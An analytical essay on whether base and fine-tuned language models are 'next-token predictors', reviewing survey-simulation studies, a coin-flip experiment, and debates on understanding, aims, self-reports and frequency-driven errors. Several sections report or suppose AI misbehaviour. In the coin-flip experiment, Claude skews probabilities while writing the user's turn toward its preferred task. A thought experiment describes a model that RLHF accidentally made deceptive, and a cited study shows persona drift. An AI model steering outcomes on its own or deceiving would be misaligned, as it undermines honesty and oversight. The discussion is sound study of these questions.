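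*SimBench* (2025) directly compares base and tuned models on real survey data. Base models were generally more accurate on questions where people disagreed than where they agreed, and tuned models showed the opposite pattern. A model could produce either pattern without much knowledge of people. If it always gives the most popular answer, its distance from the public is 0.05 when opinion splits 95/5 and 0.5 when opinion splits evenly. If it always spreads its answers evenly, the distances in the same two cases are 0.45 and 0. The results are therefore what one would expect if tuning mainly concentrates a model's answers, whether or not it also changes what the model has learned about people.

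Looking only at averages can hide the problem. *Beyond Averages* (2026) finds that models reproduce differences between survey conditions reasonably well but get the spread of answers wrong. It also finds that models preserve more of the spread when asked for a direct answer than when asked to reason first.

### A coin flip with consequences

In all these tests, a model could do better by learning more about the world or about people. More knowledge doesn't help predict a fair coin flip, so the coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues is a purer test of whether something other than prediction affects the probabilities.

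There, the user's message broke off after "it came up". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an 88% probability to heads, which led to the probability puzzle, and 1% to tails, which led to the poisoning request. The rest went to other continuations.

That figure alone would be weak evidence, since Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o outputs "heads" in 85% of ordinary coin flips. But Marks and colleagues paired each of five tasks that Claude prefers with each of five that it disprefers, and made two versions of each pair, one with the preferred task on heads and one with it on tails. A habit of outputting "heads" would cancel out across these 50 versions. The tuned model still favoured the side assigned to the Assistant's preferred task, while its base model typically did not.

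This is a very bad forecast of a fair coin. If we ignore the other continuations, odds of 88 to 1 are about 99% against 1%. That forecast has an average log loss of 2.25, compared with 0.69 for an even split.

Someone who uses "predictor" as a technical term can accept all of this, because the network returned a probability for the next token, as it always does, even though that probability was a poor guide to how coins land. The experiment can't count against this position, so the position doesn't help explain the result.

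The conditioning view could explain this result. If the model predicts conversations that people would approve of, and such conversations rarely lead to a plan for mass poisoning, then "heads" becomes more likely. Starting from even odds, approval would have to be 88 times as likely after heads as after tails, which is not absurd for these two tasks. But developers train the model on the Assistant's replies, and here it was writing the user's message, so the condition would have to have spread from what the Assistant says to what happens around it. Marks and colleagues consider a version of this, in which the network has learned to predict situations that generally turn out as the Assistant would prefer. They also suggest that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters, which would explain the result too, since the user is one of those characters.

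On the policy view, training has given the network a tendency to steer text towards some outcomes, including during the user's turn. Marks and colleagues describe a strong form of this view, in which the network itself has taken on preferences like the Assistant's. The harmful request was already in the message and the word "tails" is harmless, so a weaker form, in which the network has a general aversion to harmful text, doesn't quite fit. To avoid "tails", the network had to connect the word with the task that would follow. This looks more like steering than like a filter on bad words, though it doesn't show that the network plans ahead more generally.

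The result counts against a pure predictor, but Marks and colleagues don't think their observations as a whole do much to decide between the remaining explanations. It would help to repeat the experiment with a coin flip that determines something the Assistant will never have to do, such as which of two strangers in a story pays for dinner. If the network still favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, the effect could not depend on the Assistant having to carry out the task.

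## Which conclusions the word invites, and whether they hold

In arguments about AI, people usually use "it is a predictor" as a premise. They infer that a language model doesn't understand what it writes, that it has no aims, that its statements about itself only repeat what people say, or that it makes most of its mistakes on unusual text. The premise is true of a base model but disputed for a tuned one, so each inference could hold for one but not the other.

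### Whether a predictor can understand

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue against calling a chatbot "just" a next-token predictor. The network runs on linear algebra, but we call it a predictor rather than just a number cruncher because training adjusted its arithmetic until it predicted tokens well. Developers then adjust the same network to answer questions, give advice and tell jokes, so by the same reasoning it should count as more than a predictor.

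They illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner. When children began playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and seem to have left the main formula largely unchanged, so on this account it is still a water displacer. A tuned model is like Play-Doh because its developers changed it to suit its new use. By the same reasoning, a base model that someone prompts for cooking tips is more like WD-40.

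The best reply is that having a new function is not the same as understanding. A cash machine's function is to dispense money, but it doesn't understand money. Shanahan, who is quoted as an opponent, treats it as an engineering fact that language models predict the next token, and finds it noteworthy that this is enough to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems. In his view, a model can tell jokes and give advice by predicting tokens.

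Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also argue that calling a model "just" a predictor leaves things unexplained. Suppose one model can answer questions about baseball and another can give baking advice. The fact that both predict tokens doesn't explain why the first can name pitchers from the 1970s but can't say how to whisk an egg. They compare this description with the "gene's-eye view" of evolution, which treats genes as the only things selection acts on and so overlooks how whole genomes and organisms are organised. But prediction does explain the baseball example once the description includes what each model predicts, since one predicts text about baseball and the other predicts text about baking.

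Describing a language model as a predictor doesn't show that it lacks understanding. A calculator can be described as a collection of switches, but it can also add. Millière and Buckner call it the "Redescription Fallacy" to argue that a system can't model a cognitive capacity simply because its operations can also be explained in less abstract terms, such as next-token prediction.

Prediction can also require knowledge. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a transcript in which a student questions a physics professor. To predict the professor's answer, a model has to know some physics. Some texts are harder to predict than to write. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but predicting the primes from the product requires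 factoring it.

These examples apply to base models as much as to tuned ones. They show that perfect prediction would take a great deal of knowledge, but real models predict imperfectly, so researchers have to look inside a network to find out what it has learned. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes a study by Anthropic researchers of how Claude predicts line breaks. The network represented quantities such as the position in the line as points on spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, and compared them by rotating the curves. This is next-token prediction, but the mechanism is not a list of which tokens tend to follow which.

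The essay argues that people confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about either. According to predictive coding theory, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input. If that is right, learning by prediction does not by itself distinguish models from people.

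The conclusion might still be true for other reasons. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. Their argument doesn't depend on calling the models predictors. By contrast, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, think people may reasonably credit chatbots with knowledge, beliefs and desires, provided these terms don't imply much about what is going on inside the models. They are more cautious about consciousness.

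### Whether a predictor has aims of its own

Participants in a 2023 online discussion of RLHF disagreed about whether it matters for safety that a model is a predictor. One argued that a predictor steered by conditioning still makes unbiased predictions, and that the network may write the words of a character who wants to do harm without having the character's goals. Other kinds of fine-tuning bias the predictions, the participant said, and "the model itself is fighting you" if the biases happen to form a harmful agent.

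Christiano replied that both models produce actions that one can expect to have certain effects. He asked what the "fighting" consisted of, and said the idea felt to him like anthropomorphising or magical thinking. He also couldn't see what safety property a model would lose by predicting human demonstrators instead of internet text.

The participant answered with two thought experiments. The first used the earlier example of a model that learns to copy another model's output. In this version, developers had rewarded the original model when a probe, a tool that reads a network's internal activity, indicated that it was being truthful. The participant expected the original to score higher on the probe than the copy, because only the original had been trained against the probe. That training would have changed the original's internal activity in ways that made it harder to understand.

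In the second thought experiment, developers use RLHF to make a model seem honest and accidentally make it deceptive. The alternative is an untuned simulator, with a level of detail close to physics, conditioned to produce exactly the same deceptive text. The simulator would have no motive to deceive, just as the laws of physics have none when a real person lies. Someone who questioned the tuned model would get lies, whereas the simulator would accurately show part of the process that leads to them.

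The participant reasoned that training on text corrects a predictor. If a goal made the predictor's output stray from the data, the log loss would rise and training would push the output back. The participant agreed with Christiano about human demonstrators and did not think RLHF was inherently broken, but worried about fine-tuning that isn't equivalent to making well-calibrated predictions.

This answers Christiano's question because it locates the difference inside the network, and researchers could test the claim about probes. Someone who only reads the text sees no difference. The argument from training is also weaker than it looks, because log loss corrects only errors that show up in the training data. If a model strays on one token in a million, adding 5 to the loss each time, its average loss rises by 0.000005, which is very little for training to correct. So it is reasonable to assume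 by default that a base model has no aims, but being a predictor doesn't guarantee that it has none.

*Next token prediction is a misleading term* makes a different objection, that the phrase wrongly suggests models can't plan. Anthropic found that when a model writes rhyming verse, a candidate rhyme such as "rabbit" or "habit" can become active inside the network before the model reaches that word, and that altering this activity changes what the model writes. This kind of planning is compatible with prediction, because poets plan their rhymes and a good predictor of poems should work out which rhyme is coming. Picking an *unlikely* word to reach a better ending would be a different kind of planning, because log loss penalises it and reinforcement learning can reward it.

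The same post argues that after reinforcement learning there is "no meaningful sense" in which a model is trying to predict a particular token. If so, the inference that the model has no aims rests on a false premise. The model might still have no aims, because reward can also produce fixed habits. But the coin flips that favoured the Assistant's preferred task show the kind of bias that worried the participant in the 2023 discussion.

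Even a predictor with no aims could be dangerous. If a model predicts the commands a malicious hacker would type, and the software around it runs those commands, the damage is the same whether or not the network shares the hacker's goals.

### Whether a model's statements about itself are echoes

If a chatbot claims to enjoy puzzles, one explanation is that people often say they do and the model predicts what people say. This is a good explanation for a base model. When a base model continues a diary with "I slept badly", the sentence describes the diarist, not the network.

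In a 2025 online discussion, a commenter argued that explaining a model's answers as predictions no longer works after several rounds of tuning. The commenter thought "tries to give a useful/correct answer" described models like GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 better than "tries to predict". To answer correctly, a model needs some method of getting from questions to correct answers, which the commenter called reasoning. Parts of this method should also operate when the question is about the model, so one can't dismiss the answer as a prediction of what a person would reply. But the less a question resembles the tuning data, the more the model should rely on what it learned from text. The commenter therefore expected answers about inner experience to come partly from reasoning and partly from that text, so they would contain some information but shouldn't be taken at face value.

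Another participant objected that developers train these models first to repeat what people say and then to solve mathematics problems, and that neither teaches a model to describe its own workings. The objection is strong because rewarding correct answers does nothing to correct a false account of how the model reached them. The disputed view therefore depends on an ability learned in one area carrying over to another.

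The discussion also left out a third possibility, that developers teach models what to say about themselves. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) lists some of the statements the company used to train Claude 3, including that Claude has no body and can't remember past conversations. A person would say neither, so the model isn't copying human authors, but a model can learn to make such statements without examining itself. Anthropic had previously trained models to say that they were not sentient or to avoid the subject. The only Claude 3 trait that directly addressed sentience was a statement that it is difficult to tell. If a later model sounds less certain than an earlier one, the cause may be its training material rather than anything it has found out.

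A model's statements about itself can still be informative. Lambert reports in *An Introduction to Character Training* that in late 2025 Claude models began to describe a "soul document" that Anthropic had never announced. A researcher extracted long passages of it from a model, and Anthropic confirmed that it had trained its models on the document. The models had described their own training accurately, most likely because they had memorised the document.

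In a test called concept injection, researchers add the pattern of activity for some concept to a network while it is running, then ask whether it notices anything unusual and what the concept is. Memory can't explain success, because no text the model has seen contains the answer. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a null result on that model and reviews related work. In one replication by Lederman and Mahowald, large open models could detect an anomaly without identifying it. Apparent successes in small models may just reflect a tendency to answer "yes". On this evidence, some tuned models have limited access to their internal states, which a system that only repeated its training text would lack. But the evidence gives little support to their ordinary remarks about what they feel.

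### Whether mistakes follow how common a text is

The fourth inference leads to predictions that researchers can test. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers can foresee a language model's failures from the problem it was trained to solve, just as they can expect a bird that hides seeds to have good spatial memory. If that problem was predicting internet text, a model should do better when the task is common and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability.

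They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | What differed | Accuracy, more probable case | Accuracy, less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the version of Pig Latin is | 42% | 23% |
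| Encoding in a simple cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

Shift ciphers move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times as common online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when it was 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

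A predictor could easily make this kind of mistake. Suppose a network's imperfect reading of the cipher favours the right sentence over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong sentence is 100 times as common in ordinary text. Combining the two gives odds of 5 to 1 for the wrong sentence. Giving this much weight to how common a sentence is would be sensible when guessing a smudged letter, but it is a bad way to decode a cipher.

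McCoy and colleagues left second-stage training out of their analysis because it was much shorter than the first stage. However, both of the models they tested had been through it, so their results show that habits of prediction can survive that training. The results don't show how much the training had weakened those habits, because there were no base models for comparison.

A follow-up by McCoy and colleagues, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), tested o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of the original tasks, partly because the tasks had become too easy. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was clearly better at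 sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It made acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters, the rarer task.

Reinforcement learning therefore reduced the effect but did not remove it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1 may have favoured probable text while writing its reasoning, while choosing between lines of reasoning, or both.

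Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied the same question with small models trained from scratch on puzzle games, where they knew the right answer exactly. The base models divided their probability between moves to match the games in their training data. Reinforcement learning then made the models consistently choose whichever move the reward favoured. When the right move was rare, though, the model in each training run learned it either everywhere or not at all.

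Whether a run learned the move depended on the expected number of groups of attempts that included a success with it. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance. If the move succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a group of 8 includes a success about 0.8% of the time, so reaching 35 takes about 4,400 groups. A move ten times rarer takes about ten times as many. So how common something was in the original text can determine whether a tuned model learns it, even when the reward has nothing to do with text.

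Frequency may not be the right measure, however. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) varied how often the first stage of training included steps that simplify a problem. Reinforcement learning later combined these steps into more powerful strategies, but only if they had tended to follow one another in the training data. When the steps were about as common overall but followed one another less often, the advantage disappeared.

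The fourth inference is the most useful, because people have used it to find failures they would not otherwise have looked for. It holds in a weaker form for tuned models, though the accuracy figures for GPT-4 and o1 are not a guide to current systems. It also doesn't make the first inference valid. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues point out that isolated failures may have causes other than a missing ability. Models have miscounted the *r*s in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens, not as letters. People make systematic mistakes too, such as answering "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though the Ark was Noah's.

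### Policy, generator, simulator, character

Other words avoid some of these problems but have their own. "Policy" is accurate for reinforcement learning, where the model's probabilities are how often it takes each action rather than estimates. But to most readers the word suggests a deliberate plan, and researchers also use it for networks that only imitate, like the one that predicted human moves in Go.

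"Generator" or "generative model" is the safest choice because base and tuned models both generate text, but it is also the least informative because a network with random parameters does too. The terms can overlap even within one paper, as when *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) calls the network a generative model while describing how it receives rewards for its responses.

"Simulator" separates the network from the characters it writes, so using the word doesn't mean attributing a villain's wishes to the software. It suits a base model continuing a story, and it fits well with the persona selection model. However, a simulation is supposed to be faithful to something. A flight simulator would be a poor one if it always landed safely because passengers liked that, and reward can similarly push a language model toward what people like.

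"Character" describes what users deal with, and developers now use it as a technical term. To train Claude 3's character, Anthropic had Claude write messages that users might send, answer each one in several ways, and rank the answers by how well they fit a list of traits. Anthropic then trained a preference model on the rankings. No person compared the answers, so "text that people would approve of" doesn't quite describe the target of this training.

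The word "character" has a drawback: it names the Assistant rather than the network, which can also write other characters. The Assistant isn't entirely stable either. Lambert describes research by Lu and colleagues in which long, therapy-like conversations moved a model's internal activity away from the region associated with the Assistant. By the sixteenth turn, one model's output expressed a wish for "it to be just us, forever".

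Developers switch between these vocabularies. In 2024, Anthropic said that the later stage of training turns a model "from a predictive text model into an AI assistant", which suggests that the model stops being a predictive text model when it becomes an assistant. A more recent Anthropic tutorial, *How AI gets its character*, says that the first stage "builds a document completer" and that fine-tuning shapes it into an assistant, with both stages leaving "fingerprints" on the result. Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, go further and treat the Assistant as something the network still largely predicts. These statements don't flatly contradict one another, because the first is about what the product is for and the last is about how it works.

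### Of what, given what, scored how

Shanahan advised keeping a model's training objective in mind. *The role of philosophical thinking in understanding large language models* quotes a summary of his article, according to which emphasising next-token prediction helps stop people from overestimating or underestimating chatbots. For a tuned model, the same advice would mean mentioning the reward as well.

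Anyone who calls something a predictor should say what it predicts, from what information, and how the prediction would be scored. A base model predicts the next token of documents like those in its training data, given the tokens before it, and is scored by log loss. A reward model predicts which of two answers a rater will prefer, given the prompt and both answers, and can be scored the same way. A model trained with the Brier score predicts whether its own answer is right, given the question and its reasoning, and writes that prediction down as a confidence.

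"ChatGPT is a predictor" specifies none of these things. Someone who only means that the network returns a probability for each possible next token can say that instead. Even "GPT-4o predicts how Americans answer surveys" is incomplete, because it doesn't say how the predictions were obtained. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o is much more accurate when it writes down percentages than when it answers as one respondent at a time.
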